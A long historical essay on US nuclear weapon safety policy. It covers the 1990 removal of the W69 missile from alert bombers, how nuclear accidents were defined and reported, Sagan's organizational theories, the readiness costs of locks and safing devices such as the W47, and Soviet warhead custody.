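### Three weeks in 1990

In the spring of 1990, members of Congress questioned the directors of the three weapons laboratories about the missile. All three recommended taking it off alert bombers, according to a Washington Post story that the Roanoke Times (1990) carried on 24 May. Their testimony was impromptu and seemed to surprise both departments. Senator James Exon, who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces, said that "any reasonable person" would conclude that the government should change the deployment. According to Stevens, the Post reported on 25 May that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile where it was.

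In early June Cheney ordered the missile off alert until the study was finished. The joint team reported in July that the missile's safety was inadequate, so Barker's numbers ended up supporting Sandia. In December Cheney permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

Publicity seems to explain the timing. The new element in May 1990 was that the disagreement was public and three laboratory directors were on one side of it. The National Security Archive likewise credits Congress and leaks to the press with forcing the issue. Sandia's case had hardly changed since Peurifoy's letter in 1988, and the joint team had not yet reported. Sandia had already been pressing the point for 15 years, and Cheney had probably known of the dispute since Moe's briefing in 1989.

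But publicity could not have achieved much without the earlier work. Glenn was interested because Peurifoy had something to show him, and the directors could answer clearly because their staffs had studied the problem for years. Cheney's order also reduced readiness less in 1990 than it would have a few years earlier, because the Soviet threat was receding. Nobody can tell from a single case how much that mattered.

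Stevens calls the idea that the directors brought about the decision "nonsensical". He had heard that they were caught unprepared, and that Narath later claimed to have been "blindsided". He gives more credit to Moe, whose zeal apparently displeased his firm's military clients and who left the firm for a time. Stevens is persuasive about who did the work, but the directors could have given vaguer answers, and the Post and Exon were both reacting to what the directors said. Narath in particular had changed his position considerably since 1974, when he opposed the retrofit.

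### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee responded to the controversy by appointing three physicists to review nuclear weapon safety. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley.

Their independence was valuable because earlier outside reviews had relied heavily on Sandia. Peurifoy was the technical adviser to Moe's group, and Stevens drafted its discussion topics. William Clark's presidential task group had worked from a case study by Brodie. Sandia's analysts did major parts of the joint W69 study. Such reliance is hard to avoid in a secret field with few experts, but it makes agreement among these groups weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviews.

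The panel came too late to cause the stand-down, which Drell and colleagues describe as one of the steps the government had already taken. Stevens thinks the panel's main achievement was giving the public its first broad, unclassified account of how nuclear weapon safety worked. In 1991 Cheney and Watkins followed one of the panel's recommendations by signing a joint policy on surety.

Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who wrote for another House committee, was less worried. His *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* called the weapons' general safety record "remarkably good" and their nuclear safety record "perfect". Both statements were fair, but they did not settle the dispute over the safety of one old warhead in a burning bomber.

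The new safety committee, which gave the two departments equal votes, lasted about five years. In 1994 the Nuclear Weapons Council merged it with another committee for efficiency. Richard Hahn, an Energy Department member, objected in writing that his department would now lose any serious disagreement by five votes to one. Peurifoy had retired by then, and Sandia's representative ranked two levels below the first one it had sent.

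## How nuclear accidents were reported and what was learned from them

Sandia's safety engineers could base their arguments only on the accidents they had heard of. While researching *Command and Control*, Eric Schlosser obtained the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a formerly secret 225-page list covering July 1957 to March 1967. He showed it to two of the engineers, Bob Peurifoy and William Stevens. Stevens had written Sandia's own summary of accidents and significant incidents in 1986, but Schlosser told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither man had seen the list before, that many of the events were new to them, and that reading it upset them greatly.

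An officer who argued for readiness by calling the danger of an accidental explosion negligible was relying on a record of past accidents. That record depended on which events the services counted as accidents and whom they told about them.

### What counted as an accident

The Pentagon's definition of an accident, or Broken Arrow, as published in 1981, covered fires, explosions, lost weapons, theft and any public hazard, "actual or implied". The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a critical reprint of the Pentagon's list, gives the Navy's code words for less serious events. A significant incident was a Bent Spear, and any lesser incident was a Dull Sword.

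None of these terms referred specifically to a near-accident, an event that does little damage but leaves few of a weapon's protections working. The services filed such events as incidents, along with dented bomb cases and broken trolleys.

The distinction between accidents and incidents also changed. The 1967 list records a nuclear capsule's eight-inch fall onto concrete as an accident. In January 1966 a warhead came off a Terrier missile aboard the USS *Luce*, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Pentagon put that event on a public list of accidents in 1968, then downgraded it to a significant incident in 1981.

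Researchers compiled the 1981 list by applying the current definition to old records, and most of their decisions look fair. For example, they dropped a 1963 missile fire because only a small rocket motor had fired and neither the missile nor its warhead was damaged. They believed the list was complete but conceded that the services' reporting rules had varied in the early years.

### Thirty-two accidents and about a thousand events

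Schlosser counted about 1,000 accidents and incidents in the 1967 list over less than ten years, or about two a week. The official list of 32 averages roughly one a year.

Much of the longer list is trivial. A forklift pushed boxes of explosive castings off a trailer, for instance, and a bomb on a trolley broke away from the truck towing it and ended up in a ditch. But the list also includes events that could have taught engineers a lot. In one, a crew unloading an inert training bomb pulled out its arming wires by mistake, and the bomb went through its whole firing sequence. The Defense Atomic Support Agency had three reports of very similar accidents. They did no harm, because training bombs contain no explosive, and the official list leaves them out. However, Harold Agnew told Schlosser that he had watched handlers make the same mistake with a real atomic bomb at a NATO base in 1960.

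The official list also includes 16 accidents, by Schlosser's count, that could never have caused a nuclear explosion because the bomb was not fully assembled or had no nuclear material. The list omits a fire at Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961. A fighter on alert dropped its fuel tanks by mistake when the pilot started the engine, and burning fuel engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's conventional explosive could detonate. The American and British governments denied that the accident had happened. A hydrogen bomb in burning fuel is surely at least an implied public hazard, so the official definition of an accident does not explain the omission.

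Schlosser's count weakens the statistical case for calling the weapons safe. If only 16 of the 32 accidents could have caused a nuclear explosion, the record is compatible with a chance of up to 17 percent per accident, compared with up to 9 percent if all 32 could have.

### Four armed bombs and a loose nut

In 1962 a crew at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs from an aircraft that had been on quick reaction alert. The arming switches in all four turned out to be in the armed position.

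Paul Souder, an engineer in Stevens's division at Sandia, spent seven months looking for the cause. He traced it to a loose nut in an Air Force junction box on the aircraft. The nut had connected a disused heating circuit to the line that armed the bombs, bypassing the control box that was supposed to keep them safe.

The four switches shared an arming line, so a single fault could move them all. The Joint Chiefs had overlooked the same weakness in 1958, when they assumed that a single fault would not disable several safeguards at once.

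The Defense Department did not class this as an accident, because nothing had exploded, burned, leaked or gone missing, so it did not have to call out a response team. Stevens could support Souder's inquiry because his division also worked on the aircraft equipment that controlled the bombs. He considered it one of two incident investigations in this period that gave weapon designers essential feedback.

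The bombs were probably not close to exploding, since a parked aircraft does not produce the conditions of a real attack. But if the aircraft had crashed or caught fire, the type of switch that had prevented an explosion at Goldsboro would already have been on "arm" in four bombs. Ranked by how little protection remained, this event would be well above most of the 32 accidents on the official list.

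### A channel for accident reports

The services' reluctance to share accident data hampered Carl Carlson's 1959 safety study. He found that the data were sparse, that nobody understood exactly what had happened in earlier accidents, and that Sandia's engineers had no proper way of hearing about new ones. He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel for reporting all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Security Archive has not established whether the department ever did.

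Some information did get through. A joint center for coordinating the response to accidents opened at Sandia Base in 1958, partly because of Carlson's work. Because Sandia's specialists had taken part in earlier investigations, the Air Force almost automatically invited them to later ones. They were at Goldsboro soon after the crash. The system seems to have worked much better for large accidents than for small ones, although the small ones were far more common and could have shown which faults kept recurring.

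The services may have been reluctant because the data were secret and an accident report could damage a commander's career. An officer might also expect Sandia to respond to any report by proposing new hardware, and installing it would take weapons off alert.

### Palomares and Thule

Nobody could hide the two accidents that scattered plutonium abroad. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refueling tanker at 31,000 feet near Palomares, Spain. The bomber had approached too fast, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Palomares, Spain (1966)*. Seven of the 11 men on the two aircraft died. The bomber carried four Mark 28 bombs, and the conventional explosive in two of them detonated when they hit the ground. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation, and did not recover a third bomb from the sea until April.

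On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, destroying all four of its bombs. The cleanup removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris.

Lewis Strauss had already warned about scattered plutonium in 1958. Burr (2010) describes a precaution that another atomic energy commissioner, John McCone, proposed for the first airborne alert test that year. McCone wanted to confine the test to one base so that a crash on takeoff or landing would contaminate only that base, though this would not have protected against a collision over Spain.

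After Palomares, the Air Force's scientific advisers formed a committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Its main proposal was to consider a mechanical safing device for every nuclear bomb. Jack Howard of Sandia urged caution, because the design would have mixed safety with use control. The committee also asked for better plutonium detectors and for beacons to locate crashed aircraft, which would help with cleanup but would not reduce the chance of a bomb exploding.

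The larger changes came in 1968. Within two months of the Thule crash, Carl Walske had issued his limits on accidental detonation. Sandia set up its design safety group that year, and a review of the state of nuclear weapon safety ran into 1969. The push for stricter standards had begun before Thule, however. Stevens dates the work on Walske's limits to 1967 and 1968, and Tom Brumleve's complaint was circulating at Sandia in December 1967. The two crashes probably helped people who already wanted stricter standards to be heard. Thule led most directly to the decision to end airborne alert.

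### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare two theories about organizations that run dangerous technology. Weaver cites the book when discussing the belief that careful design and strict procedures are enough to keep such systems safe.

High reliability theory came largely from Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. It holds that a well-run organization can operate a hazardous system for a very long time with hardly any serious failures. Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex, so small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to another. Sagan added that people in an organization have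 their own interests and may hide mistakes to protect themselves.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Can make safety the first priority | Have to trade safety against other goals |
| Backup systems | Make up for parts that fail | Add complexity and can hide faults |
| Training and discipline | Produce reliable behavior | Cannot prepare people for combinations nobody foresaw |
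| Learning | Follows from mistakes and exercises | Suffers from blame, secrecy and poor information |

Nuclear forces seemed a favorable case for high reliability theory because they had money and discipline and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan therefore studied near-accidents, about which the theories' predictions differ more. His evidence included the alert during the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, and the Thule crash.

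The bomber that crashed near Thule had been flying there to watch the base's missile-warning radar. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. This was a sensible backup, but it kept a nuclear-armed aircraft close to the radar, which created a new way to get a false warning. If the bomber had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as it would in a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that the evidence as a whole favored normal accident theory.

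La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He and his colleagues had described how some organizations achieved unusually good safety records, without claiming that anyone could rule out accidents. Another objection is that normal accident theory is very hard to refute, because its supporters can explain the absence of a disaster as luck or say that one is still to come.

The second objection is strong for nuclear explosions, since both theories are consistent with there having been none. Sagan's case is better on learning. The loose nut of 1962 was the sort of unforeseen connection that Perrow described, while Souder's seven-month investigation was what La Porte would hope to see. But the investigation depended on Stevens's division happening to have the right responsibilities. The 1967 list also records the same mistakes repeatedly, including five more incidents like the runaway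 bomb trolley. An organization that learned well from small errors would have repeated fewer of them and made sure its leading safety engineers saw the list.

### When a near-accident led to a repair

Near-accidents were most likely to change a weapon's design when engineers could examine the hardware and identify a specific fault. They did this after the Goldsboro crash, which gave the Air Force a reason to finish installing a safer arrangement that already existed.

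The services more often changed a procedure, which was cheaper and did not require sending weapons away for modification. In January 1958, a wheel casting failed on a B-47 that was practicing a takeoff with a nuclear bomb at an overseas base. The aircraft burned for seven hours. According to the Pentagon's account, reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, the Air Force temporarily suspended these exercises and checked the wheels of its B-47s. This was a reasonable response to a broken wheel, but it did not address what a long fire might do to a bomb. Sandia began to study that question thoroughly only ten years later.

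Recovering a weapon after an accident could also be dangerous. In December 1964, the part of a Minuteman missile that contained the warhead came loose and fell about 75 feet to the floor of its silo in South Dakota. Sandia warned in its report, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, that removing it badly could have had serious consequences. Technicians had to take special care to protect it from static electricity.

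At other times, officials took the absence of a nuclear explosion in an accident as proof that the weapon was safe. Weaver quotes a military statement from after Palomares that the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". Palomares provided some evidence for this, since two bombs had exploded conventionally without a significant nuclear yield, as one-point safety requires. But the accident could not show how a bomb would behave in a long fire, or with a stray current on its arming line. Weaver names both this overconfidence in existing designs and the supposed conflict between safety and reliability as main obstacles to safer weapons.

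### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 a B-52 flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crew did not know that the missiles had nuclear warheads. Nobody else noticed either, and the missiles sat without a nuclear guard for hours. The mistake eventually led to a major shakeup of the Air Force's leadership.

Yet Schlosser points out that the flight was not technically an accident, and the official list still has none after 1980. Nothing burned or broke, and the risk of a nuclear explosion was probably tiny because the warheads had modern safety features. The flight is much better evidence about whether trained people and rules are protection enough. Several teams were supposed to check the missiles, and each may have assumed that another had done so.

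The following year, a maintenance crew went to check a faulty sensor in a Minuteman silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. They discovered that a fire five days earlier had destroyed cables leading to the missile without anyone noticing. The warhead was undamaged, so this too was an incident rather than an accident.

In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear force after missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were caught cheating on proficiency tests. The reviews criticized excessive inspections and a culture of micromanagement. The Air Force had also found that commanders put heavy pressure on officers to get perfect scores, although the passing mark was 90 percent. Officers who feared that one wrong answer could hurt their careers had little reason to report a small mistake with a weapon.

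## Whether the devices reduced readiness once adopted

In a May 1958 letter that Stevens reprints, the president of Sandia, J. W. McRae, wrote that he was certain existing designs had used up any "free" safety. He wanted the Defense Department to decide what it would give up for more "in terms of reliability, flexibility and operational readiness". Engineers and officers therefore agreed that a safety device adds delay or a chance of failure, but disagreed about how much.

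To settle whether a device reduced readiness, one would need to compare, before and after its adoption, how long a force took to carry out an order, how many of its weapons were available, and how often they worked in tests.

Only the figures on availability are largely public. Strategic Air Command (SAC) tripled the share of its bombers and tankers on alert between 1957 and 1960. Sealed-pit weapons and their new switches arrived in the same years, so the switches did not prevent that growth. They may have slowed it a little, but the effect would be too small to see in the alert figures because other changes mattered far more. For example, SAC split its wings of 45 B-52s into wings of 15 at separate bases. If a runway can launch one bomber a minute, the last of 45 takes off 44 minutes after the first, while the last of 15 takes off after 14 minutes, a saving of 30 minutes compared with the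 few seconds spent on a switch.

Reliability figures are mostly secret, and even if published they might not show whether the devices reduced readiness. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), written at Livermore, explains that a weapon usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests over its life. Ten tests would almost certainly expose a fault that ruins half the weapons, but they would have a 99 percent chance of missing one that makes a device fail once in 1,000 uses. Engineers can test the device itself much more often, but a new device on a bench may not behave like one that has spent years in a submarine.

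### How Strategic Command counts a lock

The Nautilus Institute obtained US Strategic Command's June 2020 instruction on weapon testing through a freedom of information request, and its director, Peter Hayes, analyzed it in March 2026. The command measures two kinds of reliability separately. Weapon system reliability is the probability that a warhead will detonate at its intended point, leaving aside enemy action. Command and control procedures reliability covers whether crews receive a valid order and act on it.

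A strong link that failed to close would lower weapon system reliability. Operating a permissive action link (PAL) instead counts as part of command and control, along with sending, receiving, decoding and authenticating the order.

To estimate the chance that a weapon will reach its target and detonate, planners multiply four probabilities:

P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × weapon system reliability × P(penetrates defenses) × P(does not clip terrain)

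This formula excludes command and control, which the services report only to identify deficiencies and trends. In Hayes's example, a missile has a weapon reliability of 0.90, and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving the order and acting on it. The combined probability is 0.765, but planners would still use 0.90. A lock could therefore fail quite often without changing the number in the war plan.

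A low command and control figure could result from problems with either the lock or the radio. Measuring the lock's share of the delay would require timing the crew from when it authenticates the order until the weapon is unlocked. If an order took ten minutes to arrive and the code took 30 seconds to enter, the lock would account for about 5 percent of the delay. Strategic Command may have such timings, but it redacted its reliability values.

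Peacetime measurements also leave out the danger that worried the Joint Chiefs most, which was losing contact with the nuclear force in wartime. General John Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the force in 27 months as its commander. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, had argued in 1987 that no single probability of keeping contact in wartime would be meaningful, because it would keep changing as explosions disrupted radio, aircraft moved out of range and backup generators ran out of fuel. The effect on readiness of a lock that depends on a message is uncertain for the same reason.

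### The locks in Europe

The first PALs did cause problems, because their batteries and chargers became unreliable. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had warned in his White House memorandum that the equipment "leaves something to be desired". Most of the problems came from immature engineering, which the government accepted so that it could install the locks quickly. Better batteries would fix them without changing the principle of the lock. Stevens does not report how many weapons the faults affected, or for how long.

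A device that requires a code delays a weapon's use by the time needed to enter it, and the code might not arrive with the order. The mechanical combination locks were probably the slowest. Under the 1962 plan, the custodian of a short-range missile or an artillery shell kept its arming plug in a safe, and somebody had to open the lock and insert the plug by hand. The total delay would grow if one custodian had many weapons. These locks were meant as a stopgap but stayed in use into the 1980s, so forces faced any delay they caused for much longer than the planners had intended.

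There seem to be no public timings for the same unit with and without locks, so the European case shows that the services had some reason to worry, but not how much readiness they lost.

### Minuteman after 1977

In 1977, SAC installed new panels in Minuteman launch centers without changing the missiles, which comes close to a controlled experiment. Whether the earlier code was set to eight zeros is disputed, but crews now needed a code from outside. That code came in the launch message, so the only added work was entering it.

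SAC was reducing the number of launch crews at the same time. It probably would not have done so if it had expected the code to cause serious delays, though it may just have wanted to save money. The Air Force now simulates launches twice a year. Crews go through the whole procedure and turn their keys, but no missile is fired. Strategic Command also wants flight tests to begin with an exercise order where feasible. These tests should expose any persistent problem with the codes, but the results are not public.

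The larger change was that an isolated crew could no longer launch on its own. As with the locks in Europe, this reduced readiness only if an order arrived without its code or the president had authorized launches in advance, though some officers may have regarded it as a loss. Airborne command posts, which can send launch commands directly to the missiles, make a loss of readiness less likely.

### The Polaris warheads that failed to arm

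A safety device did reduce readiness in the W47, the warhead for the Navy's early Polaris missiles, as the services had feared. Livermore had been unable to make the warhead one-point safe by design before nuclear testing stopped in 1958, and it could not develop a safer version without more tests. So the laboratory added a mechanical safing device that had to move out of the way when the warhead armed. Miller and colleagues report that corrosion eventually kept the device from moving fully out of the way in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled. They concluded that a "large fraction" of the W47s would be duds and that the number was rising with age.

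This official account does not give a percentage. Popular accounts often put the failures at 50 to 75 percent and cite Harvey and Michalowski, whose 1994 article is mainly about the later Trident missile. Another common claim, that three-quarters of the more powerful W47s were unusable in 1966, usually appears without a source. Some of these figures may count several faults together, because the W47's nuclear material was also corroding, and the government withdrew warheads that had corroded too far. The safing device clearly disabled a large share of the warheads, possibly more than half.

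Even the lower popular figure would have severely weakened the Polaris force in a war. Each submarine carried 16 missiles with one W47 warhead apiece. About eight warheads would have exploded if half were duds, and about four if three-quarters were. For a 94 percent chance of at least one explosion on a target, a planner would have needed four warheads in the first case and ten in the second. A switch that fails once in 1,000 uses would disable one warhead for every 500 lost to a device that disables half the force.

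The Navy would also have counted all 16 missiles as ready, because they were in their tubes and would have launched on time. Measuring reaction time and availability therefore did not reveal the fault. Polaris was especially important because an enemy could not easily find the submarines and destroy them in a surprise attack. Deterrence may not have suffered, since it depended on what Soviet planners believed, and they probably did not know about the fault. But if a president had ordered a retaliatory strike, it would have done much less damage than he expected.

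In a full test in 1962, the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a W47 warhead at a target in the Pacific, and the warhead "functioned perfectly" despite its safing device, according to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog. This one success is weak evidence that the other warheads would have worked, because a warhead with an even chance of failing would pass such a test half the time, and the corrosion became worse as the warheads aged.

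The fault was mainly in this particular device rather than in mechanical safing itself. Miller and colleagues point out that designers had already used mechanical safing devices successfully and that some weapons still had them in 1987. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, notes that such devices had worked for more than 20 years. He thought that a warhead with one could be safer than a warhead that relied on one-point safety alone, because mechanical safing also protects against a detonation that starts at several points at once.

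Some of the risk comes with any moving part. Hundreds of warheads built from the same materials will tend to age in the same way, and nobody in 1960 could have tested how the device would behave after several years in storage. An average failure rate is misleading when many warheads may share the same hidden flaw.

An officer who rejected the device in 1960 would have been right to doubt its reliability, but both of his alternatives would have been hard to defend. He could have sent warheads to sea that were not one-point safe, or waited until after the moratorium for a safer design and left the first Polaris submarines without this warhead. A new nuclear design that was one-point safe without the device eventually solved the problem. It made the warhead safer and more reliable, though Livermore needed a nuclear test to certify it.

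The W47 also seems to have been unusual. Miller and colleagues list 15 weapon systems that needed nuclear tests after deployment to find or fix a problem, and they describe a safety device turning warheads into duds only in the W47. Aging caused more of the problems. For example, an aged W45, a warhead used in Navy and Army missiles, gave only half its expected yield because of radioactive decay in one of its parts. But the list excludes electrical faults that engineers could find and fix without a nuclear test, so it is not evidence that coded locks and strong links were reliable.

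### Bombs with strong links

By the 1980s, the Pentagon required designers to put nuclear safety ahead of reliability when the two conflicted. Its priorities, in order, were nuclear safety, size and weight, protection against scattering plutonium, operational reliability, and operational simplicity. If enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) had substantially reduced reliability, a decade of designing by this list should have produced a noticeably worse stockpile.

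Miller and colleagues described the stockpile of 1987 as "extremely reliable". They were arguing for continued nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasize problems but also to credit testing with good results. Ray Kidder, their opponent in that debate, reviewed the same history in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* and also concluded that high confidence in the stockpile's reliability was justified. Neither conclusion shows how enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) affected reliability, because much of the stockpile did not yet have it.

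The B61 bomb is a closer comparison because it existed both with and without the new features. Its designers added all of them except insensitive high explosive without needing a nuclear test. This suggests the strong links did not disturb the nuclear part of the bomb, although they could still have failed electrically.

The insensitive explosive may have been riskier for reliability. Just before the W80 cruise missile warhead was due to enter service, a test at low temperature produced only a small fraction of the expected yield from its first stage. A test in the early 1980s revealed a similar but milder weakness in the B61. According to Kidder's ratings, the W80 and most of the newer B61s had insensitive explosive, but Miller and colleagues do not blame it for the problems, so a connection is only a suspicion. If the explosive was the cause, a safety measure nearly led to another failure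 like the W47's. The designers corrected the W80 before any entered the stockpile.

ENDS does not have to slow a bomber's takeoff, because an aircraft with the right equipment can send the unique signal in flight. F-4 crews had an extra task because a new bomb had to be fitted to an old aircraft, and that task would disappear as the F-4s left service.

New devices could also have delayed the delivery of weapons. Although they were defending the civilian agency's role, Bob Peurifoy and Dick Brodie ended the argument by documenting that agencies other than their own had caused every slip in the delivery schedule.

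### The end of airborne alert

After the Thule crash in January 1968, the United States stopped routinely flying bombers with nuclear weapons aboard. This was probably the largest reduction in readiness that the country accepted for safety, though it didn't involve a device.

In 1961 the Strategic Air Command (SAC) flew 12 airborne alert flights a day, each lasting about 24 hours, so it had about 12 bombers in the air at any time. If each carried four bombs, like those that crashed at Palomares and Thule, a surprise attack on SAC's bases could not destroy 48 of its weapons. Ending the flights would have been a serious loss in 1959, when the first Atlas missile had only just gone on alert. By 1968 SAC had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. Even if an attack destroyed 95 percent of them, 50 would remain, about as many weapons as the bombers had carried.

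Bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled after launch, and a weakness in the missiles would not necessarily affect the bombers. An officer who distrusted untried missiles could reasonably want both.

SAC still kept bombers on ground alert, ready to take off within minutes, until 28 September 1991. It had also shown during the Cuban missile crisis that it could turn its training flights into a real airborne alert when tension rose. In 1968 it gave up mainly its protection against an attack without any warning. There was no such attack and no nuclear explosion, but that does not prove that the flights were unnecessary or that they were safe.

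The safety gain from stopping the flights is clearer. Aircraft were involved in 84 percent of the accidents on Kidder's list, and the flights had carried complete weapons over foreign countries every day. Stopping them removed that danger at once, without waiting for new hardware in thousands of bombs.

### A missile off alert in 1990

In June 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney removed the short-range attack missile and its W69 warhead from bombers on alert. The bombers stayed on alert with other weapons, several of which had modern safety features. These included the B83 bomb, which entered the stockpile in 1983, and the air-launched cruise missile's W80 warhead, which entered in 1982. The bombers came off alert less than 16 months after Cheney's order, so any loss of readiness was brief.

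The same order would have reduced readiness more in November 1974, when Sandia first asked for restrictions on older weapons carried by alert aircraft, because none of the replacements with ENDS existed yet. The small loss of readiness in 1990 is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon could have acted 15 years earlier with as little effect. It more strongly suggests that delay can make a safety measure look less disruptive than it would have been when the danger was greatest.

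### When safety made more weapons available

The B28 bomb shows how much an unsafe design could reduce readiness. It was ready for deployment in 1958, but doubts soon arose about whether it was one-point safe. Production and delivery slowed drastically, and SAC put missions in Europe on hold during a period of high international tension. In effect, Miller and colleagues write, the bomb "was grounded". Los Alamos then switched production to the safer design it had already tested. Without that switch, the bombs already deployed would have remained under "onerous operational restrictions".

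The redesign was the practical way to get the bomb back into use. A skeptical officer could object that safety concerns had grounded the bomb, so the safer design only restored readiness that those concerns had reduced. Lifting the restrictions would also have been quicker, if the danger really was negligible. But the Joint Chiefs had themselves restricted weapons whose safety was in doubt, and civilian leaders were unlikely to let such weapons fly indefinitely.

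The coded locks may have had a similar effect in Europe, where Kennedy ordered them when he resumed sending warheads to allied forces. The warheads were sent before the locks, so any such effect came from the promise of locks, and Kennedy might have approved the shipment without ordering locks at all.

The usual alternative to safety hardware is to restrict how the services handle weapons, which can reduce readiness much more. In July 1991 Kidder proposed that, instead of adopting fire-resistant pits, the government ban nuclear weapons in peacetime from aircraft near operating runways and from aircraft that were refueling or starting their engines. That would have ended bomber alert as SAC had practiced it since 1957. Other restrictions have little effect on readiness. On the Drell panel's recommendation, the Navy stopped attaching warheads to Trident missiles before loading the missiles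 into submarines, which changes the work in port but does not reduce the readiness of a loaded submarine at sea.

| Device or measure | Feared cost | Observed cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PALs in Europe | Locks fail, or codes do not arrive | Unreliable batteries and chargers; some time to enter codes | Poor: recollections, with no counts or timings |
| Minuteman panels, 1977 | Delay; crews cut off from headquarters cannot fire | Crews must enter a code and cannot launch on their own; no known delay beyond that | Fair on procedures; test results secret |
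| Mechanical safing in the W47 | Duds | A "large fraction" of duds, rising with age | Good that it happened; poor on the percentage |
| ENDS in bombs | Duds; extra work before takeoff | No known rise in duds; an extra task for F-4 crews | Fair: general assessments, with failure rates secret |
| End of routine airborne alert, 1968 | Fewer bombers survive a surprise attack | About 12 fewer bombers in the air, at the 1961 rate | Good on scale; almost none on deterrence |
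| Short-range missile off alert, 1990 | Alert bombers carry fewer weapons | One type of weapon off alert, under 16 months before the bombers stood down | Good on dates; effect on war plans secret |
| Safer design for the B28 | Lost production and time | The bomb returned to use | Good: an official account, though its authors favored testing |

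## Soviet custody of warheads compared with American practice

Until the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union stored nearly all its nuclear warheads separately from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. This practice reduced readiness far more than any American lock or switch did. It therefore tests the deterrence premise, the claim that delay or failure would matter to deterrence or to the outcome of a war. If minutes mattered as much as SAC believed, the Soviet Union should have been a tempting target because it needed hours to prepare its weapons.

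### The 12th Main Directorate

Early Soviet weapons, like American ones, had to be assembled by specialists. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the Soviet nuclear industry stored, assembled and delivered the weapons during the first decade. Political and military leaders apparently had to decide jointly to release them to the troops. Podvig warns that the record is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

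In 1958 the job passed to the 12th Main Directorate, a new part of the Ministry of Defense. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* likens it to the US Defense Nuclear Agency combined with the American units that guarded nuclear weapons. If ordered, the directorate's troops would take the warheads out of storage, move them to a designated point, and mount them on missiles or load them on aircraft. Podvig does not say how long these steps took, but they must have taken much longer than the 15 minutes SAC allowed its crews.

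The directorate that held Soviet warheads was military, but its officers were separate from those who could fire the missiles, so neither group could launch a nuclear missile alone. American custody, by contrast, had passed from civilians to the services that would use the weapons.

An informant told the CIA (1963) that the KGB, the Soviet security service, guarded the depots and escorted warheads to their units in special railway cars. This account is secondhand, and the duties it describes overlap with those Podvig assigns to the 12th Main Directorate. The KGB may have mainly guarded and watched the weapons while the directorate looked after them.

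The navy was the main exception. From the late 1950s, a ship's crew took custody of its nuclear torpedoes and missiles when the ship loaded them.

Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, found that the Soviet Union gave its East European allies aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons but kept custody of every warhead. It had 16 storage sites in East Germany, and the East Germans had no say in where the sites were or how the weapons might be used. NATO's alert aircraft, by contrast, were already loaded with American bombs.

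### Forces on alert in 1962

Soviet and American strategic forces differed most in the early 1960s. Most of the figures below come from Norris's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), and Podvig describes how the Soviet Union kept its weapons.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total warheads, October 1962 | About 26,400 | About 3,300 |
| Long-range bombers | Half of SAC's force on ground alert, and some aircraft in the air | About 160, none of them armed in peacetime |
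| Intercontinental missiles | 132 to 182 operational during the Cuban crisis | About 42, with their warheads probably in storage |
| Strategic weapons on peacetime alert | About 1,500 | Probably none that could reach the United States |

Norris estimates that the United States could have attacked with about 3,500 weapons with all its forces ready, so a little over 40 percent of those weapons were on alert on an ordinary day.

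Soviet forces raised their readiness during the crisis, and Moscow announced on 21 November that its rocket troops were returning to normal. It is unclear how many warheads left storage in the meantime.

### Warheads in Cuba

The Cuban deployment severely tested central control because the warheads went overseas to troops who expected an invasion. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) list 98 tactical warheads on the island: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs. The island also held 36 warheads for medium-range missiles that could reach American cities.

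Nikolai Beloborodov, the colonel in charge of the warheads, took his orders from the head of the 12th Main Directorate. In *The War was Averted*, he recalls that by 10 October his men had moved the first shipment into guarded stores near the troops, with some stores more than 1,100 kilometers from the port. The warheads were still kept apart from the troops, but they were now much closer, so the two could be brought together more quickly.

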